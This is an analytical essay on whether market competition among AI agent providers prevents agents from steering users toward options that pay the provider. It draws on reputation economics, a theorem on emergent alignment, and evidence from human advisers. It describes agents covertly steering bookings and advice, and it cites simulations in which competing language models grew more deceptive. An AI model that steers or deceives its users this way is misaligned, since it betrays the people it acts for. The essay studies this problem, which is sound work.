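# Whether competition among providers keeps AI agents faithful to their users

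## How competition could keep an AI agent loyal, and what it needs to work

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, including searching, comparing options, negotiating, filling in forms and paying. Suppose a traveller asks one to book three nights in a quiet hotel near a conference, for less than $200 a night. Two hotels fit the request equally well, one at $150 a night and the other at $180, but the more expensive one pays the company behind the agent a $24 commission on the stay. The agent books the more expensive hotel. The traveller sleeps well, stays under the limit and is pleased with the service, despite paying $90 more than necessary.

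This invented case illustrates most of the problem. The company that supplies the agent is the *agent provider*, whether it trained the underlying model or only runs somebody else's. The traveller is the *principal*, the person the agent acts for. *Fidelity* is the degree to which an agent pursues its user's interests when they conflict with those of the provider or a third party, here the hotel. *Steering* means moving a user toward an option because it benefits the provider or a sponsor. One hope is that competition will prevent steering, because a provider whose agent steers users will damage its reputation and then lose customers to a provider whose agent doesn't. Whether this happens depends on facts about the market, and economists have worked out fairly precisely which facts matter.

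An agent can also book the more expensive hotel because it never found the cheaper one, which is incompetence rather than disloyalty. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) write in *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economic survey of what AI agents may do to markets, that people will want "capable, knowledgeable, and faithful agents", meaning agents that are able to do the task, informed about what the user wants, and inclined to act on it for the user's benefit. A failure of any of these looks the same to the traveller, who gets a bill for $540 instead of $450. The provider earns nothing from a blunder, so it has every reason to fix blunders, and better technology will help. But it earns $24 from steering the traveller to the more expensive hotel, and better technology may only make the steering smoother. Over many bookings, honest mistakes should be spread across all sorts of hotels, while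 steering favours the ones that pay the provider. A traveller with only one booking can't see that pattern.

### The case for relying on competition

The classic argument comes from Klein and Leffler's *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981), which examines what could hold a firm to its promises if no court would enforce them. In their model, a firm sells a product whose quality buyers cannot check before paying. The firm can cheat by making a cheaper version and selling it at the price of the good one. It keeps the difference for one period, but then buyers find out and never return. So the firm keeps its promise as long as the profits it would lose on future sales are worth more than the one-time gain. The managers in the model place no value on honesty for its own sake, and much of the argument's appeal is that it doesn't depend on anyone's goodwill.

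Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, reached a similar result by looking at prices. When buyers cannot see quality in advance, high-quality goods sell at a premium above their cost. The premium repays the seller for building a reputation. It also discourages the seller from cutting quality for a quick gain, because the seller would lose that reputation, and the premium with it, once buyers caught on.

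Buyers also don't have to be perfect judges. Rogerson (1983), in *Reputation and Product Quality*, studied markets where customers judge quality imperfectly even after using the product, and found that better firms still end up with more customers, because fewer of their customers leave dissatisfied and word of mouth brings in more new ones.

Competition looks promising as a way to keep AI agents loyal. Switching could be easy. Narayanan and Kapur argue in *Up the Stack*, an essay on the business of AI, that the underlying models are at present largely interchangeable. At least three companies have stayed at the frontier with models that behave alike, openly available models are good enough for a growing share of uses, and routing tools remove most of the difficulty of moving software between models. Users could also have good information about agents. Shahidi and colleagues expect heavy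 demand for evidence of how agents perform, including benchmarks and personal recommendations, and they expect people to use their current agents to interview and test new ones. An outside tester can give an agent the same request a thousand times, changing only which hotel pays commission, which nobody could do to a human travel agent without arousing suspicion. Providers can also use loyalty as a selling point. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish "bring-your-own" agents, which a user carries from site to site, from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to visitors as a bowling alley lends shoes. Bowling-shoe agents are convenient but may steer users' choices, and Shahidi and colleagues note that worries about this could reduce demand for them.

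The combined case for optimism is strong. Users who feel ill served can leave easily, testers can expose what users miss, and providers who foresee both will not steer users in the first place, so ideally no provider ever has to be punished.

### Why an agent's work is hard to judge

All of this assumes that somebody finds out when an agent is disloyal. Economists sort goods by when a buyer can judge them. A buyer can judge a *search good* by inspecting it before paying, and an *experience good* by using it. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, Darby and Karni (1973) added a third class, the *credence good*, whose quality the buyer cannot judge well even after using it. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006), a review of the theory, gives car repair as a typical example. If a mechanic replaces the whole engine when a small adjustment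 would have been enough, the customer can tell that the car runs again but not that the replacement was unnecessary. Similarly, a taxi passenger who doesn't know the city can't tell whether the driver took a longer route than necessary.

A hotel booking has something of each. The traveller can see the price and the address on the screen beforehand, and finds out what the mattress is like on the first night. Whether this was the best room available for the money is a matter of credence, because it depends on an *unseen alternative*, the deal that another agent would have found. The traveller could look for that deal by spending an hour comparing hotels, but saving that hour was the reason for using an agent. In *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets*, LaMontagne gives a similar example of an agent that shops for car insurance. The customer is happy with the price but can't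 tell whether it was the best offer, or whether the agent had an incentive to promote sponsored policies.

Users may also overlook a poor deal because they value the effort an agent saves them. Shahidi and colleagues point out that people will sometimes use an agent to get a decision of similar or even lower quality than their own, because it takes them much less effort. Someone who has accepted that tradeoff expects to overpay a little now and then, so they may not notice when the agent is steering them.

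Some tasks are easy to check. A user can confirm in a minute that an agent found the cheapest direct flight on a given day, and can check a program by running its tests. Narayanan and Kapur suggest, as one of their more speculative points, that quality is hard to judge in collaborative and judgement-heavy work, where no objective standard exists, but not in automation. They add that buyers who cannot compare quality rely on reputation and trust, which slows switching even when it is technically easy. This is a problem for the optimistic case, because the users who rely most on a provider's reputation are the least able to supply the observations that would keep it accurate.

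Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, examine competition in such markets when reputation plays no part. They attribute fraud to two conditions: the seller knows more than the customer about what the customer needs, and it is cheaper to have the same party make the diagnosis and do the work. Both conditions hold for an AI agent that chooses a hotel and books it. In their model, two suppliers compete on price and customers can get a second opinion from the other supplier at some cost, yet no equilibrium is free of fraud. They deliberately leave out reputation (customers in the model do not care which supplier is which), so the result does not refute Klein and Leffler, but it does suggest that price competition alone does not keep experts honest.

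Dulleck and Kerschbamer are more hopeful. In their model, experts can commit to prices that leave them nothing to gain from fraud if customers are alike, if taking a diagnosis elsewhere is costly enough to keep customers with the expert who made it, and if customers can either see which service they received or hold the expert liable for doing too little. A provider that charged a flat fee and took no commissions would be making this kind of commitment, but although users see the fee, they don't see any commissions. Experiments on credence goods, which are part of the record on human advisers, give some idea of how well such commitments work with real people.

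### When honesty pays

A small calculation shows how good the information has to be. Suppose a provider earns a profit of m dollars a month from a user, and steering adds s dollars. A steered user leaves with probability q each month. The provider values a dollar of next month's profit at δ dollars today, where δ is slightly below 1 to account for interest and the chance that the user would have left anyway.

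An honest provider collects m this month, δm next month, δ²m the month after, and so on, which adds up to m/(1−δ). A steering provider collects m + s this month, but the user is still there next month only with probability 1−q, so each month is worth δ(1−q) times the one before. That adds up to (m + s)/(1 − δ(1−q)). Honesty pays when the first sum is at least as large as the second:

m(1 − δ + δq) ≥ (m + s)(1 − δ)

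The term m(1−δ) appears on both sides and cancels, leaving mδq ≥ s(1−δ), or

**q ≥ s(1−δ)/(mδ)**

A provider that considers steering for just one month faces the same condition, because it gains s now and, with probability q, loses a user whose future business is worth δm/(1−δ).

To illustrate the condition with invented numbers, suppose the traveller takes one trip a year like the one above, so that the $24 commission averages s = $2 a month, and suppose δ = 0.95. If the provider otherwise earns $5 a month from the traveller, honesty is more profitable once q reaches about 2%. That means one steered user in fifty has to leave each month, which doesn't seem like much. If the provider otherwise earns only $0.20 a month, as it might from somebody on a free plan, q has to reach about 53%. If it earns less than about $0.10, it would steer even if every steered user left at the end of the month.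 The required q also depends heavily on the provider's patience. With δ = 0.99, it falls to about 10% for the user who brings in $0.20 a month.

This is similar to but simpler than a formula in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (Shapiro 1980), the working paper that preceded the 1983 article. In that formula, the premium on a good product must equal the interest rate times what the seller would save by cutting quality to the minimum. If buyers observe the true quality only some of the time, the required premium rises in inverse proportion to the probability that they observe it. If only one act of steering in ten is detected, the user has to be worth ten times as much to the provider for honesty to be profitable.

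The margin m therefore matters as much as the departures do, so more competition may not always be better for the customer. Klein and Leffler show that at the perfectly competitive price, where an honest firm earns nothing above its costs, a firm always does better by cheating because it has no future profits to lose. Buyers have to pay more than that price to make their business worth keeping. Narayanan and Kapur expect competition to push the price of running models toward cost, and AI companies to respond by selling products that customers find hard to leave. Both prospects are worrying, because a price war lowers m, while lock-in raises m but lowers q. Shahidi and colleagues think it possible that agents, like search engines and social media, will end up free to use and wholly paid for by advertising. The money that makes a user worth keeping and the money that makes steering tempting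 may then come from the same advertisers.

### Noticing, leaving, and having somewhere better to go

The departure rate q is the product of three chances: that a steered user notices the steering, that a user who notices is able to leave, and that a user who can leave has a more loyal agent to go to or some other better way of getting the task done, such as doing it by hand. If 10% of steered users notice in a given month, half of those can leave, and half of those have somewhere better to go, then q is 2.5%, just enough to protect the $5 traveller in the example. Halving any one of the three chances would remove that protection, and if any one is zero, so is q. To judge whether competition can keep agents faithful in a given market, we therefore need to find out whether anybody could notice disloyalty, whether users could leave, and whether a more loyal rival would stand to gain.

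In the hotel booking, competition is most likely to fail because the traveller doesn't notice the better alternative. The obvious remedy is *multihoming*, using several competing providers at once. A traveller who gives the request to two agents sees two prices and can compare them. Most people will not do this for every purchase, though they might for a mortgage.

A user's ability to leave depends on the *switching cost*, which is what the user loses in time, money, data or convenience by changing provider. Narayanan and Kapur describe easy switching between models that sit behind a piece of software, but they say that finished products are harder to leave because they accumulate a customer's history, documents and habits. A user may know that an assistant is slanting its advice and still stay because moving would be a greater nuisance. That can be a sensible choice, but it means the provider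 does not lose that customer by steering.

In theory, ordinary competition can help meet the need for a better rival, but only up to a point. *Competition with Imperfectly Observed Offers* (Wolitzky, 2026) models sellers who offer a product at a fixed price to buyers who see only a noisy signal of its quality. With a single seller, buyers can never trust fully, because the seller would exploit them if they did. With more sellers, each gains less from cutting quality, because a poor product is less likely to produce the best signal among many. Buyers can therefore be less suspicious, and more trade takes place. But if the signals are too noisy, there is no trade at all, however many sellers enter.

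More rivals may even make the user's problem harder. *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies a loyal personal agent that chooses among recommendations from competing platforms, each of which can exaggerate how well its product fits. If the agent keeps no record of past exaggeration, there is an equilibrium in which every platform claims a perfect fit and the agent's choice is no better than random. Keeping a record helps, but the agent can check only the product the user consumes, so each new platform adds a record to fill without adding any checks. In one worked case, the user's old platform offers a value of c, between 0 and 1, one newcomer offers 1, and all the others offer 0 while claiming 1. With twenty platforms and c = 0.5, the user averages at most 0.15 over the first ten rounds, even though a product worth 1 is available throughout.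 Staying with the old platform would have given the user 0.5. A person choosing among rival agents, all advertised as loyal, is in much the same position, and probably makes fewer than ten important purchases a year.

The analysis so far assumes that users find out one at a time, which may be too pessimistic. Klein and Leffler assumed the opposite, that consumers freely tell one another everything, so a firm that cheats a single buyer becomes a "notorious" cheater and loses all of them. They acknowledged in a footnote that slower communication, forgetful buyers and a steady inflow of new ones would raise the premium needed to keep a firm honest. AI agents must fall somewhere between these extremes, but even a little publicity makes a large difference. Suppose a provider has a million users, each with a one in ten million chance, in any month, of catching the agent steering and publishing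 convincing proof. If only the user who caught it left, that chance would be far too small to deter the provider. But the chance that at least one of the million does so is nearly 10% a month. If a quarter of all users then leave, the provider loses an average of about 2.4% of its users for each month of steering, which is more than the 2.1% needed to protect the $5 traveller. A journalist, a rival company or a testing laboratory could also catch the agent and publish proof without being a customer, which is the main reason to take outside audits seriously.

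Publicity fixes only the first link. The quarter of users who leave must still be able to, and must have somewhere better to go. Publicity also doesn't protect the users who bring in 20 cents a month. Even if exposure were certain every month and a quarter of users left each time, q would be 25%, and the condition requires 53%. Steering may also be hard to prove if an agent steers only some users, because a single odd booking looks like a mistake.

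A bad reputation also has to stay with whoever earned it. Klein and Leffler assumed that a cheat could not return to the same trade under a new name. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) drop that assumption, thinking of software agents that trade under identities that cost little to create. In their model, a good reputation brings an agent more business, which gives it more to lose but also lets it take more money in a single betrayal. If the agent can easily abandon its identity and quickly rebuild a credible record under another, reputation may not keep it honest at all. Customers of a well-known AI laboratory have little reason to worry about this, since the company cannot easily change its identity. But a small firm that has built an AI travel agent on another company's model can close its app and launch another under a new name.

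## A proof that rival providers with biased models can still serve the user

Reputation keeps a provider honest because dishonesty could lose it future business. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) prove that competition can also protect the user in a model where providers have no future business to lose. Every provider may want to mislead her, but they want to mislead her in different directions, so whenever she is badly served, at least one of them would do better by offering her honest advice. This is probably the best theoretical argument for relying on competition, and its assumptions are explicit enough to check one at a time.

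### The players and the market alignment condition

A user has to choose an action, such as taking a particular drug. How good each action is for her depends on a state of the world that she doesn't know, such as which illness she has. She has some information, perhaps her symptoms, and the AI models have other relevant information. Her utility, u(a, y), is how good action a is for her when the state is y. Each provider i has its own utility, Uᵢ(a, y), which also depends on the action and the state.

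Each provider first commits to a *conversation rule*, which fixes how its model will reply to anything the user might write, given what the model knows. Collina and colleagues have in mind a company that releases a trained model with fixed weights. The user then sees the rules, decides how to question the models, draws the correct conclusions from their answers and takes the action that looks best to her. The providers anticipate all this when they choose their rules. A set of rules is a *Nash equilibrium* if no provider could do better by changing only its own rule. The theorems cover every such equilibrium, so their guarantees to the user don't depend on which one the market reaches.

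The benchmark is U\*, the expected utility the user would get from a single perfectly aligned model, whose provider had exactly her goals and chose the rule best for her.

The central assumption is the *market alignment condition*. It holds if there are weights w₁, …, wₖ, none of them negative and together adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that for every action a and every state y

**| w₁U₁(a, y) + w₂U₂(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y) | ≤ ε**

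Some weighted average of the providers' goals comes within ε of the user's goals, apart from a constant that doesn't affect anyone's choices. No single provider's goals have to be close to the user's. Nobody has to know the weights or compute the average, because the proofs require only that the weights exist.

Collina and colleagues offer two main reasons why this would be true of a real market. The first is that commercial biases may cancel. Suppose each model is sponsored by a different drug company, so each provider wants patients to get well but also wants them to take its sponsor's drug. One company's gain is another's loss, so if all the companies take part, the biases average out and leave the patient's interest.

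The other reason is that developers may all be aiming at the user's goals and missing at random, in which case the average across many developers is close to those goals. With ten possible actions, ten possible states and ε = 0.1, Collina and colleagues' formula requires 415 independent providers for a 95% chance that the condition holds. This is a worst-case figure and fewer might be enough, but the market for frontier models has nowhere near that many independent developers. In a market with a handful of providers, the argument has to depend mainly on biases that cancel.

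### Two results for a user who consults every model

In the first main result, the user talks to all the models in separate conversations. The result assumes that a perfectly aligned model could teach her which action is best, given everything that she and the models know between them. This holds, for example, when a conversation lets a model tell her everything it knows. Under this assumption, her expected utility in every equilibrium is at least U\* − 2ε. The proof considers what would happen if a single provider switched to honest advice, and it needs the outcome to be the same whichever provider switches. The assumption ensures this because a user who learns the best action will take it, no matter who told her.

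The second result requires her to learn only roughly how good each action is, but it assumes that she behaves in a simple, predictable way. She reports her current estimates truthfully in every round, and at the end she usually, but not always, picks the action that looks best (economists call this *quantal response*). Her information and the models' information must also overlap, so that each is worth less to someone who already has the other. She then falls short of the best possible outcome by at most 2ε, plus losses from errors in her estimates and from the randomness in her choice. The bound on the estimation errors shrinks extremely slowly as the conversation gets longer. With two actions and a 5% allowance for conversations that fail, bringing that bound down to 0.1 takes about 120 trillion rounds. The result shows that rough learning can be enough in principle, but I wouldn't read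 it as a guarantee about any actual conversation.

Consulting several biased models isn't enough by itself, as Collina and colleagues show with a courtroom example. A judge gets 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one, and the defendant is guilty with probability 2/3. The prosecutor always prefers a conviction and the defence lawyer always prefers an acquittal, but their utilities add up to the judge's. Suppose each lawyer plans as if the other didn't exist. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because a judge who learns nothing will convict. The defence lawyer recommends acquitting every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones, the most the judge can be persuaded to acquit. The judge listens to both and averages 5/3 instead of the maximum of 2. So a traveller who puts the same request to two agents gets the full benefit only if the two providers know they are competing and adjust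 to each other.

### Theorem 6: the user picks the best provider

The third main result, Theorem 6, covers a user who relies on a single model, as most people do. After the providers have committed to their rules, she works out how useful each model would be to her and picks the best one. Collina and colleagues suggest that she, or her employer, might do this by signing a contract with one provider after a trial period. A provider she doesn't pick still has a stake in what she does, just as a drug company profits when a patient takes its drug on somebody else's advice. Theorem 6 needs no assumption about what an aligned model could teach her. If the market alignment condition holds, her expected utility in every equilibrium is at least U\* − 2ε.

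The proof is short. Suppose there were an equilibrium in which the user's expected utility, V, was less than U\* − 2ε.

1. Let any one provider switch to the ideal rule, the one that a perfectly aligned provider would choose. That model is now worth U\* to the user, which is more than any other model offers, so she picks it.
2. She now uses only that model, and it follows the ideal rule whichever provider runs it. The outcome is therefore the same no matter which provider switched.
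3. In an equilibrium, no provider gains by switching. So each provider's expected utility under the ideal rule is no higher than its expected utility now.
4. Multiply each provider's inequality by its weight wᵢ and add them all up. Because no weight is negative, the inequality survives: the weighted average of the providers' utilities is no higher under the ideal rule than it is now.
5. By the market alignment condition, that weighted average is always within ε of u − c. Under the ideal rule it is therefore at least U\* − c − ε, and at present it is at most V − c + ε. Hence U\* − c − ε ≤ V − c + ε, which means that V ≥ U\* − 2ε. This contradicts the supposition, so no such equilibrium exists.

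Less formally, if the providers' goals average out to the user's, they can't all prefer an outcome that is much worse for her. At least one of them would rather she had honest advice, and that provider can make this happen on its own, because she will switch to it. Collina and colleagues add that the condition has to hold only for outcomes that could arise in an equilibrium or under the ideal rule.

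### An example with two drugs

Some invented numbers show the proof at work. A patient has to take one of two drugs. The right one is worth 1 to her and the wrong one is worth nothing. Drug 1 is right with probability 0.6, and the models can tell which is right in her case. Both providers value her health as much as she does, but provider 1 also gains 2 when she takes drug 1 and loses 2 when she takes drug 2. For provider 2 it is the reverse. With equal weights the biases cancel exactly, so ε = 0. (These payoffs fall outside the 0-to-1 scale that Collina and colleagues use, but rescaling them changes nothing in Theorem 6.)

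| Advice the patient follows | Patient | Provider 1 | Provider 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always drug 1 | 0.6 | 2.6 | −1.4 |
| Always drug 2 | 0.4 | −1.6 | 2.4 |
| Whichever drug is right | 1 | 1.4 | 0.6 |

Provider 1 gets a total payoff of 1 + (2 × 0.6) − (2 × 0.4) = 1.4 from honest advice, and provider 2 gets 1 − (2 × 0.6) + (2 × 0.4) = 0.6.

Suppose both models always name drug 1. Provider 1 is satisfied with its 2.6. Provider 2 gets −1.4 but could attract the patient and get 0.6 by making its model honest, so it defects.

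Provider 2 could profit more from a biased model than from an honest one. Out of every 100 patients, drug 1 is right for 60. Provider 2's model could recommend drug 2 to just under 40 of those 60, as well as to the 40 who need it. Patients would still do slightly better than before, and provider 2 would get almost 1.8. But provider 1 could then win the patients back with a slightly more accurate model that leans toward drug 1, and provider 2 could respond in the same way. This is like a price war, except that the providers compete on accuracy, and it can end only when every patient gets the right drug.

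If both providers instead earn their commission on drug 1, each gets a payoff of 2.6 from always naming that drug and 1.4 from honesty, so neither switches to honesty. The patient gets the wrong drug 40% of the time, even though she knows exactly how good each model is and can switch for free. Adding ten providers with the same commission wouldn't help her, but adding one that took no commission would, because all the weight could then go on that provider. If the commission's gain and loss were each below 0.5 instead of 2, both original providers would prefer honesty even without a competitor, because they also care about her health.

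### Tests of the condition and of the prediction

Collina and colleagues tested whether a weighted combination of models can match a person's values much better than the best single model does. In one test, a language model prompted to rely on common sense stood in for the user and scored 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset. A hundred rewordings of the same prompt stood in for a hundred imperfectly aligned AIs. In another test, the user's values were people's average ratings of films in the MovieLens dataset, and the AIs were again a hundred versions of one prompt. The researchers fitted non-negative weights on part of the data and measured the squared error on the rest. The best combinations had about 52% less error than the best single AI on ETHICS, and 71% to 75% less on MovieLens, depending on whether the weights had to add up to 1. Prompts for quite different characters, such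 as a utilitarian, a legal analyst or a fan of action films, gave similar results.

In a third test, Collina and colleagues tried to match individual Americans' answers in Pew polls with combinations of nine language models. The best combination with non-negative weights consistently came closer to a person's answers than the best single model did, and the fit generally improved as they added models.

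These results are encouraging about the geometry of preferences, but they are weaker evidence about markets, because the hundred AIs were one model given a hundred prompts, not companies earning commissions. The researchers also measured average errors, whereas ε is the largest error for any action in any state, so a combination that fits well on average may still be badly wrong on the one question where money is at stake. Simple averages of the AIs did poorly, and on MovieLens they were worse than the best single AI. If the AIs' errors had been independent and random, a simple average of a hundred of them should have been very accurate. It seems more likely that the AIs shared a bias, which is a problem for the argument that random errors cancel.

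The researchers also simulated the game in Theorem 6, using small tables of utilities with five or six providers. Each provider began with the rule it would choose without rivals, and the user picked the best of these. The other providers then took turns offering rules that were better for both themselves and the user, until none could find such a rule. The user always did at least as well as the theorem guarantees, and often much better, although in some cases the worst equilibrium matched the bound exactly. In most cases, adding a second provider brought a significant gain, so a market may not need many competitors to get much of the benefit. The abstract of the conference version of *Emergent Alignment via Competition* adds that competition does not always help when the market alignment condition fails, as one would expect from the case of two providers with the same commission.

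### What the user has to know

The first step in the proof of Theorem 6 depends on the user knowing how much each model is worth to her. If she can't tell that the honest model is better, she won't switch to it, and the provider gains nothing by offering it.

The proof can be adapted to show how much this matters. Suppose she moves only when a rival is better than her present model by more than some amount t, either because she can't detect smaller differences or because they aren't worth the trouble of moving. The same steps then guarantee her U\* minus 2ε or t, whichever is larger. In the original drug example, where the biases cancel perfectly, t = 0.4 is enough to remove her protection. Both models can go on naming drug 1 to everyone, because an honest model would be better by exactly 0.4 and she wouldn't move for that. It is hard to say how large t is for real users, but it may well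 be large, since people with weaker agents in a marketplace test at Anthropic did not notice the difference, and few buyers in a bookshop experiment noticed a chatbot steering them. A hospital that compared models on past cases with known outcomes could reduce t much further than a patient could.

Collina and colleagues acknowledge that their proof makes strong assumptions. It assumes that the user interprets every answer correctly and that the providers find the equilibrium of a game that is hard to solve even in simpler versions.

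### Whether providers can commit

Theorem 6 also depends heavily on commitment, the assumption that the rule the patient evaluated is the rule she gets. Suppose provider 2 has attracted the patient with an honest model. If it could then secretly change the model to recommend drug 2 every time, and she kept trusting it, its payoff would rise from 0.6 to 2.4 and hers would fall from 1 to 0.4.

*Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), a benchmark of honesty in AI advice, makes the opposite assumption, on the grounds that AI advisers usually can't bind themselves to a policy that outsiders can verify. It uses an older economic model of *cheap talk*, which is advice from someone who knows the facts and can describe them in any way. The adviser sees a number between 0 and 1. The user wants to match that number, while the adviser wants her to choose a slightly higher one. If this gap, the adviser's bias,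 is 0.01, the adviser can credibly tell her at most which of seven intervals the number is in. If the bias is 0.12, she can learn only whether the number is above or below 0.26. A modest bias can therefore remove most of the information from the advice, even if the adviser never says anything false.

Real providers are somewhere between commitment and cheap talk. Retraining a model is slow and expensive, so Collina and colleagues think commitment is a reasonable assumption for current AI. But a provider can change the instructions or the list of offers it feeds to the model without retraining. Collina and colleagues themselves expect cheap talk to become more relevant as agents begin to remember and adapt between sessions.

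### Providers that earn money from being chosen

Theorem 6 assumes that providers care about what the user does, not about who advised her. That assumption fits a drug company that sponsors a model, but not a travel agent that earns a commission only on the bookings it makes itself, or a company that charges a subscription.

If the user can judge the models, adding this kind of revenue helps her. Suppose that, in the market where both providers earn a commission on drug 1, only the provider she picks receives it. The other provider then gets only 0.6, the value it places on her health. If it offered an honest model instead, she would pick it and it would get 1.4, so it switches and the bad equilibrium no longer holds. Competition for customers can therefore protect a user even when all the providers are biased in the same direction.

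If the user can't judge the models, revenue goes to the provider whose model seems best to her. *Moloch's Bargain* simulates language models competing for customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% increase in social media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. This happened even when the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful.

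The model by Zheng and colleagues, in which platforms gain from being chosen and users can check only what they consume, falls between these two cases. In their simulations with artificial data, users whose agents kept no record of past exaggeration did worse on average than if they had stayed with their original platform, however many platforms there were. Users whose agents kept records were still behind on average after 64 rounds. After 4,096 rounds, far more than the number of hotels most people will ever book, competition had put them ahead by about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, though about a third of them were still worse off for entering the wider market.

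### Whether the biases cancel

The remaining assumption is the market alignment condition itself, and there is some evidence on whether AI models err in different directions. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, put 568 forecasting questions with known answers to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are older models from three rival companies. The average correlation between the errors of any two models was 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If three forecasts have equally large errors with that correlation, averaging them reduces the variance of the error by only about 15%, compared with two thirds if the errors were independent. All three models also overestimated the chance of a yes answer, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and no weighted average of their forecasts can remove that shared bias. Some of the correlation comes from the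 events themselves, since any two forecasters who say 50% will be equally wrong about how a coin lands, but that applies to human forecasters too.

The problem may get worse as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that larger and more accurate models have highly correlated errors, even when they come from different companies and have different architectures.

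Both of these works are about mistakes, whereas a provider that steers users does so deliberately. They are evidence against random errors cancelling out, but they don't show that commercial interests coincide. Drug companies disagree about which drug a patient should take, but all of them would rather sell her a drug than have her take none. Suppose each of two companies gains b when she takes its own drug. If she has to take one or the other, their biases average out to a constant, b/2, which the c in the formula absorbs. If she could also take nothing, the average is no longer constant. The smallest possible ε with equal weights is then b/4, and her guarantee falls by b/2. She might still do better than that, but the theorem no longer ensures it.

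I suspect many markets for AI agents are like this. Rival shopping agents may favour different shops, but they all gain when the user buys something. Competition should then do more to help her find the right kettle than to help her learn that her old one is fine.

### Many users, and models that treat them differently

Theorem 6 covers one user, or many users who all want the same thing. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends it to users who want different things. The outcome then depends heavily on whether a provider can treat those users differently. In the *personalised* game, each provider commits to a separate conversation rule for each user, as a chatbot with accounts and memory might. In the *anonymous* game, each provider has one rule for everybody, like a company that publishes its model's weights.

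In the personalised game, a fairly mild version of the market alignment condition is enough. Each provider's utility has to split into one part for each user, and each user's goals have to be close to a non-negative combination of the parts that concern her. In every equilibrium, each user then does nearly as well as she would with a perfectly aligned provider that had only the information the relevant providers share. The proof is much the same as before. If one user is badly served, some provider can gain by making her a better offer without changing what it offers anyone else.

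In the anonymous game the same condition can fail completely. To put numbers on Collina and colleagues' counterexample, suppose two users are each trying to name a number from 1 to 11 that both providers know. A user gets 1 for a right answer, nothing for a wrong one and 0.1 for declining to answer. Provider 1 gets 1/3 if user 1 is right and 2/3 if user 2 declines. Provider 2's payoffs are the same with the users swapped. A provider with a single rule for everyone can't inform one user without informing the other. Informing both would earn it 1/3, while silence earns it 2/3, so both providers can stay silent in equilibrium, and each user gets 0.1. With personalised rules, provider 1 tells user 1 the number and provider 2 tells user 2. Both users then get 1, and each provider gets 1/3, less than the 2/3 it would have got if both had stayed silent.

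Anonymous models can still serve everyone if each provider's own utility is close to a non-negative combination of its users' utilities and if it can reveal everything it knows. This condition is much stricter, because each provider's interests must partly align with those of its users. In the anonymous game, one new user with different preferences can also ruin the guarantee for existing users, whereas in the personalised game they keep it. In a test of both versions of the condition on polling data, with demographic groups as users and language models as providers, the errors were about 30% to 40% larger for the stricter version. When respondents were grouped by political ideology, the models' answers were consistently worst at matching those of very conservative respondents.

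Personalisation comes out surprisingly well, since a provider that knows a user better also knows better how to steer her. In the proof, she is safe because she can evaluate the personalised rules that rival providers offer her. But she sees only her own rules, so she has to evaluate them largely by herself. She can learn little from a friend's good experience or a published test, because a provider may treat other accounts differently from hers. When everyone uses the same model, a journalist who catches it steering users has evidence that applies to all of them.

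## What competition did for the clients of human advisers and experts

Theorem 6 protects a user who knows how much each model is worth to her. People who hire an estate agent, a financial adviser or an insurance agent rarely know this about the person they hire, though they usually have many to choose from. Sellers in these trades have competed for decades, so if competition alone could keep experts loyal to clients who can't judge them, that loyalty should be visible in these trades.

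### Estate agents selling their own homes

An estate agent typically earns a percentage of the sale price. Suppose she personally keeps 1.5%, and that waiting another ten days would raise the price of a $300,000 house by 3.7%. The owner would gain about $11,000 before commission, so an agent selling her own house has good reason to wait. When she sells a client's house, she would gain less than $170 for ten more days of viewings and phone calls, which gives her good reason to tell the client that today's offer is the best he is likely to get.

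In *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*, Levitt and Syverson (2008) compared the homes that real estate agents sold for clients with the homes they sold for themselves. After controlling for observable differences between the houses, the agents' own homes sold for 3.7% more and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer. Unmeasured quality is unlikely to explain both figures, because nicer houses should also sell faster. If agents were more patient than their clients, that would explain both figures, but not the further finding that the distortion was larger where agents had a greater informational advantage.

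A client has almost no chance of noticing that an estate agent sold his house too early, because he sees only one sale at one price and never learns what the house would have fetched ten days later. A more patient agent can't easily win his business, because every estate agent promises to get the best price.

Doctors seem to treat themselves differently too. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) mentions a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than a doctor or a doctor's relative to undergo one of seven major operations.

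### Financial advisers with public records

Unlike home sellers, clients of American financial advisers can check a free public record of their adviser's past. The industry's self-regulatory body, FINRA, runs a database called BrokerCheck that lists each adviser's jobs, customer disputes and disciplinary history. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, used it to follow all roughly 1.2 million advisers registered between 2005 and 2015.

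About 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct, and about a third of those were repeat offenders. The median settlement paid to a customer was $40,000. Advisers with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct, so clients could have avoided much of the risk by looking up an adviser's record.

Firms did react to misconduct, and roughly half of the advisers who committed it had lost their jobs by the following year. But 44% of those who lost their jobs found another in the industry within a year, so about seven in ten offenders were still giving advice, or giving it again, soon afterwards. The ones who moved went to firms that paid 10% less, employed more people with records of misconduct, and were less likely to dismiss anyone for a new offence. Egan and colleagues found the same pattern among advisers whose firms had closed, where everyone had to look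 for work regardless of their conduct.

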